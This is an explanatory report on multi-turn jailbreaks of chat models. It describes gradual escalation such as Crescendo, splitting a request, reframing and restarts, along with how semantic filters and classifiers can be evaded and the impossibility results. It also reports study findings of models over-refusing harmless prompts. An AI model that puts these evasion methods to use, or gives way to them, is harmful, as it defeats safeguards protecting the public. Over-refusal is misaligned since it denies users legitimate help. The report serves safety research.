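# Multi-turn jailbreaks and why safety limits defined by meaning weaken over long conversations

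## How chat models refuse, and what a multi-turn jailbreak is

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Developers also train these models to decline certain requests, for instance for help with weapons, malware or fraud. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give output its developers trained it to withhold. Early jailbreaks were mostly single messages, often hand-written templates. In a multi-turn jailbreak the user spreads the work over several turns, and later messages build on the model's earlier replies. (A turn is one user message together with the reply to it.)

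A model may refuse a request at turn one and grant it at turn eight. The model itself is the same at both turns, and only the text it reads has changed.

### What the model reads before it replies

Before each reply, a chat model reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, because it keeps no memory between turns. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a program that talks to Claude sends this full history with every request by default, though an option in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers store the history so that the program sends only what is new. Anthropic also lets developers write the earlier replies themselves, so the replies in a history may not be the model's own. Researchers can therefore construct any conversation they like and see how the model continues it.

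### How a model learns to refuse

Developers write policies about what a model should decline. The model learns these policies from examples and rewards, and they do not run as code before each reply.

Training starts from a base model, which can only continue text. The developer gives it pairs of prompts and wanted replies, and in some of the pairs a harmful prompt comes with a refusal. For each pair, training minimises

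$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the next word or word fragment of the wanted reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that fragment. In effect, refusals become more likely after prompts that resemble the harmful ones in training. A few examples go a long way. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

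It is harder to control what counts as resemblance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, then tested them on two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. When the safety examples had the usual form, a stock apology followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful prompts. It also failed to properly answer about 60% of the harmless ones; for example, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the apology from the training replies and kept the explanation, the model answered 71% and 60% of the prompts in the two harmless sets. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. They conclude that the stock phrase ties refusal to surface wording. The models were small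 and had little safety training, so the figures will not carry over to commercial products. Still, a model that seems to have a rule against harm may partly have learned to react to certain words, and a user who changes those words may change the outcome.

Commercial developers add reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its use of this step. Its earlier models learned a boundary between full compliance and outright refusal, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That made them brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer to one neutrally phrased technical request, then refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the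 test from the user's intent to the model's output. Each training reply receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A complete answer with a moderate violation might earn 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a vaguer but fully safe one might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the vaguer answer.

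Safety training does not guarantee robust refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models, looking for refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, do not reduce its general ability, and can be corrected with small edits. No method met all three criteria, and they warn against treating current training as a solved defence. Training may cover long conversations especially poorly. In *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that safety datasets contained few long, complicated conversations and suggested, as an intuition rather than a finding, that models would be more lenient in them.

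### Safety classifiers

Products often add safety classifiers, separate models that label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For newer models, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists wider categories, including cyber harm, and warns that harmless work can trigger the classifiers.

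Refusals from a classifier and from the model look different to a developer and affect the rest of the conversation differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the reply ends with a special status code, and the refusals continue until the developer removes or rewords the offending turn or clears the history. When the model itself declines, it does so in ordinary text, the refusal becomes part of the history, and the user can ask again. Most research on multi-turn jailbreaks concerns refusals from the model, although anyone who tests a commercial product tests the model and its classifiers together.

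### Fuzzy limits and exact limits

From here on, this report uses a harmless example in which a chat model hosts a guessing game. The model knows that the secret word is "lantern", and its instructions are to give fair hints without revealing the word.

The game's designer could block every reply that contains the string "lantern". This limit is exact because a program can check it without judging meaning, just as it can check for a missing file permission. But the host can easily get round it by describing a lantern without naming it. The rule "Do not give the word away" is fuzzy, meaning that a text can violate it by degree, depending on how close its meaning is to something forbidden. "It is an object" gives away very little, "people carry it at night" gives away rather more, and "a portable lamp with glass sides" gives away nearly everything. No particular hint marks the point where the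 host breaks the rule. OpenAI's safety score also treats violations as a matter of degree, with middle values for borderline cases.

### The formal definition

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks, write the exchange as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q_t$ is the message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, the list of message-and-reply pairs from all earlier turns. Adding the pair $(q_t, r_t)$ to this history gives $H_t$. The attacker has a harmful goal and chooses $q_t$ after seeing the earlier replies. The attacker only sends and reads text, so they don't need to know how the model works internally. In some methods, the attacker plans all the messages in advance and revises one only when it fails, while in others the attacker writes each message based on the conversation so far.

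*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a structured review of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, requires a multi-turn jailbreak to include at least two attacker messages with their replies, or several conversations that the attacker coordinates. This excludes single messages that contain a made-up dialogue. An attack succeeds if at least one output within the allowed number of turns scores high enough against the attacker's goal.

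Sun and colleagues had earlier simplified a model's safety training to a threshold, with the model refusing any prompt whose toxicity exceeds some value. An attacker can then look for a last message that stays under the threshold by itself but amounts to the forbidden request when combined with the history. In the guessing game, "and what do people call that?" seems innocent to anyone who hasn't read the previous six turns. Real models do not compute one toxicity score for the latest message and ignore the rest, so the threshold illustrates the attack more than it describes the model.

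### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

In gradual escalation, the attacker opens with a broad question about a harmful topic, then repeatedly asks for slightly more than the model has already given. By turn eight, for example, the attacker may be asking for only a little more than the previous answer gave, but far more than the first did. Crescendo, a well-known attack, works this way.

A player who splits the task asks questions that look harmless, such as how many letters the word has, whether it contains an "n", and which letter comes third. No single reply reveals the word, but the player combines the replies afterwards to work it out.

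Repeating and reframing both mean making the same request again after a refusal, changing only its wording or stated reason. For example, the player asks for the word outright, the host declines, and the player asks again, perhaps claiming that the game is over and the scorekeeper needs the answer.

An attacker can also start a new conversation and ask the same opening question. The new conversation contains nothing from the earlier attempts, but a model's replies vary by chance. If a fresh attempt works with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 2% chance per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, without any effect from conversation history. Erosion is a rise in the chance of compliance caused by that history. An experimenter who lets an attacker both continue and restart conversations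 has to work out whether erosion or repeated attempts produced a success.

Real attacks mix these patterns, and researchers classify them differently. Li and colleagues put escalation and task-splitting in one family because in both, earlier turns affect how the last request reads. Three further families cover attackers who revise their strategy, attackers who explore several coordinated branches, and attackers who divide a goal among separate sessions. They do not count bare repetition or rephrasing as a multi-turn jailbreak, and they count a batch of independent attempts as branching only if the attacker uses one attempt to guide another.

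The distinctions affect how much a monitor needs to see. A monitor that reads one message at a time can catch a blunt request for the secret word, however often the player repeats it. A question about the third letter gives it little evidence on its own, so the monitor needs to see the whole session. If the player spreads the letter questions over several games, it also needs to link the games.

### Success rates, judges and budgets

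Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that they count as successful jailbreaks. The choice between goals and attempts matters because an attacker who succeeds once in fifty attempts on every goal has an ASR of 100% by goals and 2% by attempts. Many researchers take their goals from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful behaviours. Zhang and colleagues use its standard subset of 159 behaviours and count ASR by behaviour.

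A judge decides whether a reply counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, but in large experiments it is usually another language model. A judge differs from a safety classifier. Li and colleagues point out that the judge scores output against the attacker's goal, whereas the monitor in a deployed product can use only what it can observe.

Judges disagree widely about whether an attack succeeded, because a reply can refuse the final request and still supply useful pieces of it. Zhang and colleagues rescored the same attack outputs and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. On GPT-4o, the success rate of the Foot-In-The-Door attack fell from 86.8% under its own judge to 17.6%. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, which reversed the ranking of the two. Foot-In-The-Door's drop of nearly seventy points is too large to blame on strictness alone, although requiring unanimity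 will exclude some real successes.

An attack success rate (ASR) is very hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the attack budget, which is the number of turns, retries and restarts an attacker may use. Zhang and colleagues ran each method once with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges, and once with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The ASR of ActorBreaker, a method that can switch to a new line of approach when one fails, dropped from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%, which suggests that differences of a few points between runs mean little.

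### Why a single-message test cannot show turn ten

A test that sends one message and scores one reply measures $M(q_1 \mid H_0)$, where the history $H_0$ is empty. At turn ten the reply is $M(q_{10} \mid H_9)$, where $H_9$ contains nine user messages and the model's nine replies, so a good score on the first turn doesn't show how the model will respond on the tenth. The test can overestimate or underestimate how often the model refuses later in a conversation, since the history might make refusal less likely or, by revealing what the user is after, more likely.

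Adding a fixed history solves only part of the problem. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended conversations with language models, separates static tests from interactive ones. A static test uses an existing transcript, whereas in an interactive test the model's reply affects what comes next. Jailbreaking is interactive because what the attacker sends at turn five depends on how the model answered at turn four. To find out how well a model resists an adaptive attacker at turn ten, a tester needs a human or automated attacker to carry the conversation to that turn.

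### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study multi-turn jailbreaks in several ways, which answer different questions. Theoretical work can establish, under certain assumptions, which gaps a limit based on meaning must leave, but not how often a real model fails. Attack experiments show that failures occur and count them for a given judge and budget, though a low count may only mean that the attacker was poor. Turn-by-turn measurements show when in a conversation the model stops refusing.

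To learn whether the history caused the change, researchers need controlled comparisons that vary only the history. For example, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the attacker's messages unchanged and measures how much of the preceding history an experimenter can delete. Studies of a model's internals go further and look for the computation behind a refusal, but they require access to the model's parameters, so in practice they are mostly limited to openly released models.

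Tests of commercial products cover the systems people use, but outsiders cannot switch off the classifiers around the model, so they test the two together. Records of real use show what users do without a researcher's prompting, but only in cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Trials of defences measure protection against the attacks the researchers chose, and an attacker who knows about the defence may choose different ones.

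## Why limits defined by meaning have no exact edge

The simplest fuzzy limit that anyone could program compares a message with a description of something forbidden, and blocks the message if the two are too close in meaning. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Deception*, wrote this rule down under the name "semantic firewall". An administrator supplies a text $R$ that describes the violation and a threshold $T$, and the firewall blocks a prompt $P$ when

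$$\text{sim}(P, R) > T$$

They meant it as a concept, since developers had not published how their filters worked. But people do build filters like this. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that store known unsafe prompts in a database and block any new prompt whose similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold.

To compute similarity, the filter needs an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning. A model called a sentence encoder produces it. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

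$$\cos(p, r) = \frac{p \cdot r}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This rule has an exact threshold that a program can check. With $T = 0.75$, a similarity of 0.749 passes and 0.751 doesn't. But the threshold doesn't match the boundary between harmful and harmless content. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) makes this gap explicit. It defines safety with a threshold and an ideal oracle, but since no one has such an oracle, it substitutes a classifier trained on sentence embeddings.

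### Borderline texts

Changing one word can make a harmful request harmless while leaving most of its embedding unchanged. Kim and colleagues measured how close such pairs are by matching each of 250 unsafe prompts with a similar safe one and comparing the pairs in eleven encoders.

The encoders turned out to use very different scales. Two randomly chosen prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 in one encoder and 0.72 in another. In the second of these, a threshold of 0.75 would sit less than one standard deviation above the average for random pairs, so it would block a great many innocent prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each result:

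$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - m}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the encoder's average for random pairs. A score of 0 now means "no closer than two random prompts" and 1 means identical in direction.

Averaged over the encoders, the safe and unsafe prompts scored 0.36 when they differed in figurative language and 0.42 when they differed in the meaning of an ambiguous word. The encoders handled both fairly well, but did worse (0.59) when only the context differed, as when one prompt asks about an act in a video game and the other about the same act in real life. They did worst on history (0.64), where one prompt asks a factual question about a sensitive event and the other invites the model to justify the event.

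In a further test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words, then kept the version closest to the original. The average similarity between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. These averages are lower bounds, since an even closer safe prompt may exist. But GPT-4 had instructions to change little, so some of the similarity was built in, and all the prompts were short and in English. Larger encoders also separated safe prompts from unsafe ones better. Within one family, the average similarity fell from 0.68 for the smallest encoder to 0.60 for the largest.

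A threshold could still work if unsafe prompts were reliably closer to each other than to their safe neighbours. Kim and colleagues checked how many of each unsafe prompt's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category of harm. Requests for private information clustered well, but disinformation and hate speech did not, probably because both cover so many topics. So a filter that has stored one disinformation prompt may miss another on a different subject, and may block a harmless prompt that shares most of the stored prompt's words.

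The same difficulty appears in replies. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a method that needs only safe examples. It averages the embeddings of replies known to be safe, then scores a new reply by its similarity to that average. The test compared safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts in two human-labelled datasets. The method did about as well as guessing, which gives an AUC (the chance that a random safe reply scores above a random unsafe one) of 0.5. Its AUC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545 across four encoders.

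The geometry explains why. Two replies to one prompt share a topic, so their embeddings have a lot in common whether or not they are safe. If $\mu_s$ is the average embedding of safe replies and $\mu_u$ that of unsafe ones, the average advantage of a safe reply is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert}$$

and nothing keeps this above zero. Unsafe replies can lie further along the "safe" direction than safe replies do. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives a more useful direction, and Kadadekar got an AUC of 0.588 to 0.738 that way. Even so, when he set the threshold to let through about 5% of unsafe replies, this better score accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe replies in one of the datasets.

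Trained classifiers do much better than either method on ordinary test sets. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a small neural network that separated harmful from benign prompts using Llama 3.1-8B's internal activations, on a test set that included disguised requests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier on sentence embeddings, wrongly flagged 5.4% of benign prompts at its default threshold, and its developers recommend sending cases near the threshold to a person or a slower model. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots 1,024 replies to each of three prompts. Safe and unsafe replies form clear clusters for two of the prompts and overlap more for the third.

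These findings are compatible if most texts are easy and a minority are borderline. Kim and colleagues and Kadadekar looked for hard cases, as does an attacker, who needs only one message to get through. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe automated attacks on image generators that use each allow-or-block decision to infer where the threshold lies, until they find a wording just under it. A stricter threshold would catch more of these wordings but also cause more false alarms. *Disciplined Diffusion* cites earlier work in which image safety filters had a false positive rate as high as 99%.

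### Splitting a request

A borderline message contains nearly all of the forbidden meaning. If a user splits that meaning across several messages, no message needs to contain more than a small part of it, as with the questions about single letters in the guessing game.

Suppose that the forbidden description $R$ is an arrow of length 1 made up of four equal parts at right angles to each other:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4)$$

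Each $e_i$ is also an arrow of length 1, and stands for a message that asks for one part. The cosine between any one of these messages and $R$ is 0.5, so all four pass a threshold of 0.75 when the filter checks them separately. Now let the filter join the first $k$ messages, and suppose that the embedding of the joined text is simply their sum. Its similarity to $R$ is

$$\cos(e_1 + \dots + e_k,\, R) = \frac{k/2}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}$$

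That gives 0.71 for two messages, 0.87 for three and 1.0 for four. A filter that reads the whole conversation therefore blocks at the third message, while a filter that reads one message at a time never blocks.

Checking the whole conversation can also fail. If the user first sends four messages on unrelated subjects, with vectors at right angles to $R$ and to each other, the similarity after all four parts is $4/(2\sqrt{8})$, or 0.71, and the conversation passes. Real encoders don't simply add messages together, so these numbers don't predict what a given product will do.

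Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe the general case, which they call mosaic prompts. A forbidden text $w$ can be written as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

where the $e_i$ are harmless pieces and $S$ is the structure that puts them together. If the user collects the pieces in separate conversations, a more accurate filter within each one would not help, because every piece really is permissible.

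But the user has to know $S$ and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can be a lot to assume. If a model will print any letter of the alphabet, it reveals nothing to a user who must already know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. The player in the guessing game needs less knowledge, because the host tells the player where each letter goes. Splitting is therefore most worrying when the pieces are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

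### Judging each request by the last one

So far the filter has compared everything with a fixed description $R$. Suppose instead that it asks only whether a request is close enough to the last one it allowed, and accepts any cosine of at least 0.95. That permits a turn of about 18 degrees. Five such turns in the same direction add up to a right angle, where the cosine with the opening request is zero. If $R$ lies at a right angle to a harmless opening, the user can reach it like this:

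| Request | Similarity to the last allowed request | Similarity to $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A filter with a fixed $R$ and a threshold of 0.75 would have blocked the third request, but the relative filter would allow all the requests. The steps do have to lead toward harmful content, since random steps will mostly lead somewhere harmless.

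A chat model might come to behave as if its own last reply were a guide to what is acceptable, even though a developer would be unlikely to program that rule. Each small concession would then move the standard for the next.

This drift has the same form as the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap. Both statements seem true, but applying the second 9,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. In the guessing game, "It is an object" is a fair hint, and a hint that reveals only slightly more than a fair hint is also fair, so after enough small steps "a portable lamp with glass sides" is fair too.

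Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some think there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps, but that nobody can know where it is. Others think truth comes in degrees, so "one grain fewer is still a heap" is almost but not completely true, and the shortfalls add up over thousands of grains. The second answer fits the arrows example, where each step looks negligible but five of them make a right angle.

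A fixed threshold avoids the paradox by rejecting its second statement. The designer sets a point at which one more revealing detail turns a fair hint into an unfair one. That point is arbitrary, and two nearly identical hints on either side of it get opposite treatment. The paradox shows that a tolerant rule leads to an absurd conclusion, but it doesn't show that hosts or chat models follow such a rule.

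### What theorists have proved

The examples above use one kind of filter and convenient numbers. Some researchers have proved more general results, but each result depends heavily on its assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, look at the model itself. They treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

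$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small. But the weight changes with the text that the model has read. After a prompt $s$, the badly behaved source has weight

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

so a prompt that $P_-$ would be much likelier to write than $P_+$ pulls the whole model towards $P_-$. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence of such text favours $P_-$ by at least $\beta$ on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. They then prove that there is a prompt with

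$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that makes the model behave about as badly as $P_-$ is guaranteed to behave, up to a margin $\varepsilon$.

Because $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, making a behaviour very rare protects less than one might expect. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 18$ and $\beta = 5$, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, the badly behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Its weight rises to about 5% after three sentences and 88% after four.

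The theorem requires the badly behaved source to stay bad whatever text comes before it, and to remain distinguishable from the good one. People often leave out these conditions when they summarise the result as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be triggered". Nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They studied a personality trait (agreeableness) and anti-immigration views, not help with weapons or crime. With that stand-in, the original model began behaving badly after roughly the three sentences that the formula suggested.

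They also prove a theorem about conversations, and it favours the model. If the user doesn't push hard enough at the start, the model's first replies will probably be well behaved. Those replies enter the history and count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt to guarantee the same result. The main extra term is

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta} \sum_i |a_i|$$

where $|a_i|$ is the length of the model's $i$-th reply and $\beta'$ is the largest average shift per sentence. On one set of measurements Wolf and colleagues put the ratio at 1.5, which means about one and a half sentences of pushing for each sentence the model writes. In this framework, then, a history full of refusals makes the next refusal more likely. The formula for the weights also implies the reverse: once the model has written something that $P_-$ would be likelier to write, its own words count for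 the attacker. The theorem does not cover that case.

Glukhov and colleagues examine what an outside filter could do, regardless of which model it guards. For requests that involve computer programs, they use Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour belongs to some forbidden class. They point out that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to real computers, although malware detection is also hard in practice.

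Their other result does apply to texts of limited length. They make two assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user knows how to decode it.

If the player and the host agree that "nice weather today" will stand for "lantern", a filter that reads only the host's replies cannot distinguish the code from small talk. The proof generalises this to any permitted text $x$ and any forbidden text $y$. Some code turns $y$ into $x$, and the user may know that code, so the filter ought to block $x$. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or permit nothing.

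Splitting takes this further, because even a filter that permits only two different outputs lets one bit through per reply, and the bits add up over many replies. Seventeen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one word out of 100,000, since $2^{17}$ is 131,072.

The assumptions are strong, and Glukhov and colleagues discuss them. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, though a model that can run programs makes fewer. More importantly, the proof covers only filters that read the output alone. A filter that also reads the user's messages might notice the player and the host agreeing on a code. Glukhov and colleagues expect such filters to face the problem of judging programs and mosaic prompts, but the all-or-nothing result does not cover these filters.

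Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the cost of filtering. A filter is normally much cheaper to run than the model it protects. If it weren't, they argue, one could use the filter in place of the model. Their construction exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a way to encrypt a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra processors cannot shorten. One version requires the solver to square a number again and again, $t$ times in a row:

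$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The person who made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give $n$, and can use them as a shortcut.

The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle, which looks just as random. A model that has the decoding method can recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and carry out the instruction. A filter with much less computing time cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

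Ball and colleagues prove only that some model behaves this way, and they accept that the model they construct is contrived. Their result for output filters holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but there they construct the definition of harm as well as the model. They defend contrived examples by pointing to cryptography, where odd theoretical weaknesses have become real ones. In 2016 an attacker stole over 60 million dollars by using a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had seen as an edge case. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it is weak evidence about today's jailbreaks, most of which use plain language that a filter can read with little compute.

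### Why safety training leaves gaps

These theorems do little to explain why models trained to refuse fail so often on fairly ordinary attacks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation based on how training works and identifies two failure modes.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can word a request so that these goals conflict. For example, the request may include a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply that makes a refusal unlikely if the model follows it. The model still has its safety limit, but the other goals outweigh it.

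*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns its general abilities from a very wide range of text and its refusals from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand requests in forms that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues' clearest case was requests written in unusual text encodings, which the model could understand even though the limit it had learned didn't extend to them.

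They used both ideas to design attacks on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the test requests, including all 32 taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The researchers also checked that the supposed mechanism mattered. One attack required GPT-4 to begin its reply with a particular opening, and the attack stopped working when they replaced that opening with "Hello!" Those models are long out of date, so the success rates are not evidence about current ones.

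The explanation has lasted better, though it remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation by proposing that a model may resist several techniques one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them.

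Wei and colleagues studied rewritten single prompts and did not let the attacker alter the message history, so their study provides no direct evidence about long conversations. Both failure modes could easily occur in long conversations too. If safety datasets contain few of them, as Sun and colleagues observed, safety training may have hardly covered how a model should respond at turn ten. And if the model has already answered half of a question, the most plausible continuation may be to answer the other half.

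Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or attackers will use abilities that the model has and the mechanisms lack. Ball and colleagues reach a similar view using cryptography. The agreement is encouraging, although Wei and colleagues base their argument on attacks that worked, while Ball and colleagues base theirs on an artificial model.

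### Gaps are not erosion

The lack of an exact edge does not by itself imply that any model will give way if the user keeps talking. That conclusion requires two more steps.

Proving that a harmful prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. The prompt lengths in Wolf and colleagues' theorems are for prompts drawn from a badly behaved source that an attacker normally cannot reach. The results from Glukhov and colleagues assume a model that follows arbitrary codes without mistakes. Still, the theorems are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises that a filter based on meaning will never fail.

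The other missing step concerns time. Imagine a model that treats a given message in exactly the same way wherever it appears in a conversation:

$$M(q \mid H) = M(q) \quad \text{for every history } H$$

If a model judges each message without regard to earlier turns, a given message has the same chance of success at turn one and at turn ten, however fuzzy the model's limits are. An attacker who sends more messages will find more gaps in those limits, but the limits won't weaken over the conversation unless the model's judgments also depend on earlier turns.

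Borderline texts and splitting both work against this unchanging model, because more turns give the attacker more attempts or more pieces to collect. Only the filter that compares each request with the last one allowed becomes easier to get past as the conversation goes on. An exact limit can also weaken over time. For example, a program that prints the secret word after the tenth question follows an exact rule, but it reveals the word to anyone who asks ten questions.

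The history can also make refusal more likely. It does so in Wolf and colleagues' conversation theorem and in the splitting example, where the filter blocks at the third message only because it takes the first two into account. Finding out which effect is stronger in a real model requires testing.

### What exact limits can and cannot do

Glukhov and colleagues suggest replacing a list of banned words, which a misspelling can defeat, with a much stricter exact limit, a fixed set of approved templates. An e-mail assistant might choose between a template for requesting a meeting and one for a payment reminder, and other software would fill in the names and dates. The provider can check every template in advance. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the assistant much less useful, and that a lookup table could replace the most restrictive version.

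They also recommend access control, a standard method in computer security. Every user, tool and file has a level of trust, and a tool carries out an instruction only from a user or model at the tool's level or higher. A program enforces this by comparing the two levels without reading the request, so reframing or repeating the request can't change the result. The person who assigns the levels can still make a mistake.

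Exact limits work well for actions. If a model has no permission to delete a file, it cannot delete it, even if a user persuades it to try. Exact limits work badly when the harm depends on what the words mean to a reader. The same payment reminder may be honest or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and whether anyone owes the money. Harassment, disinformation and dangerous instructions can take endless forms, so nobody can list the forbidden strings in advance. An exact rule can at best use a proxy for harm, as a speed limit is a proxy for dangerous driving. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones who stay under the limit.

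The designer of the guessing game could also set an exact limit. She could keep the word from the host and give it ten hints that she has checked together, so that no conversation can reveal more than those hints contain. Or she could allow free questions but have a program cut the host off after ten yes-or-no answers. Ten answers distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so out of 100,000 words about a hundred would remain on average. Either way, the player can't get past the limit by persisting, but the host can no longer make up a hint to suit the question, which was the reason for using a chat model.

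## Multi-turn attacks and their published success rates

Every published multi-turn attack is based on a guess about why a model that refused at first will later comply. Some researchers think related text builds up in the conversation history until it outweighs the model's training to refuse. Others think a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, or that it misses a harmful purpose when the questions look harmless one by one. A fourth view is that every model has weak spots, and an attacker finds them by adjusting after each refusal. These guesses are compatible, and most attacks draw on more than one. A high success rate is only weak evidence for the guess behind an attack.

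### The first automated attacks

Crescendo, the best known of these attacks, was introduced by Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker escalates gradually, mostly by asking the model to develop something in its last reply, and so rarely has to name the harmful goal. Russinovich and colleagues believe this works because models follow patterns and give the most weight to recent text, especially text they generated.

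Crescendo was first tested by hand on ten tasks against seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, although a filter on Google's service caught the output in two of those.

In an automated version of the attack, GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages for up to ten rounds per conversation. It pursued each of 50 goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, in ten separate runs. Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs and achieved 98% of the goals at least once. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs and achieved every goal at least once. On another 100 goals, from HarmBench, it succeeded in 63.2% of runs against GPT-4 and achieved 91% of the goals at least once.

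GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes marked an attack as a failure because the reply broke safety rules, even when its own output stated that the reply did what the attacker wanted. Russinovich and colleagues added a second GPT-4 judge to check the first one's reasoning and reviewed the highest-scoring replies themselves.

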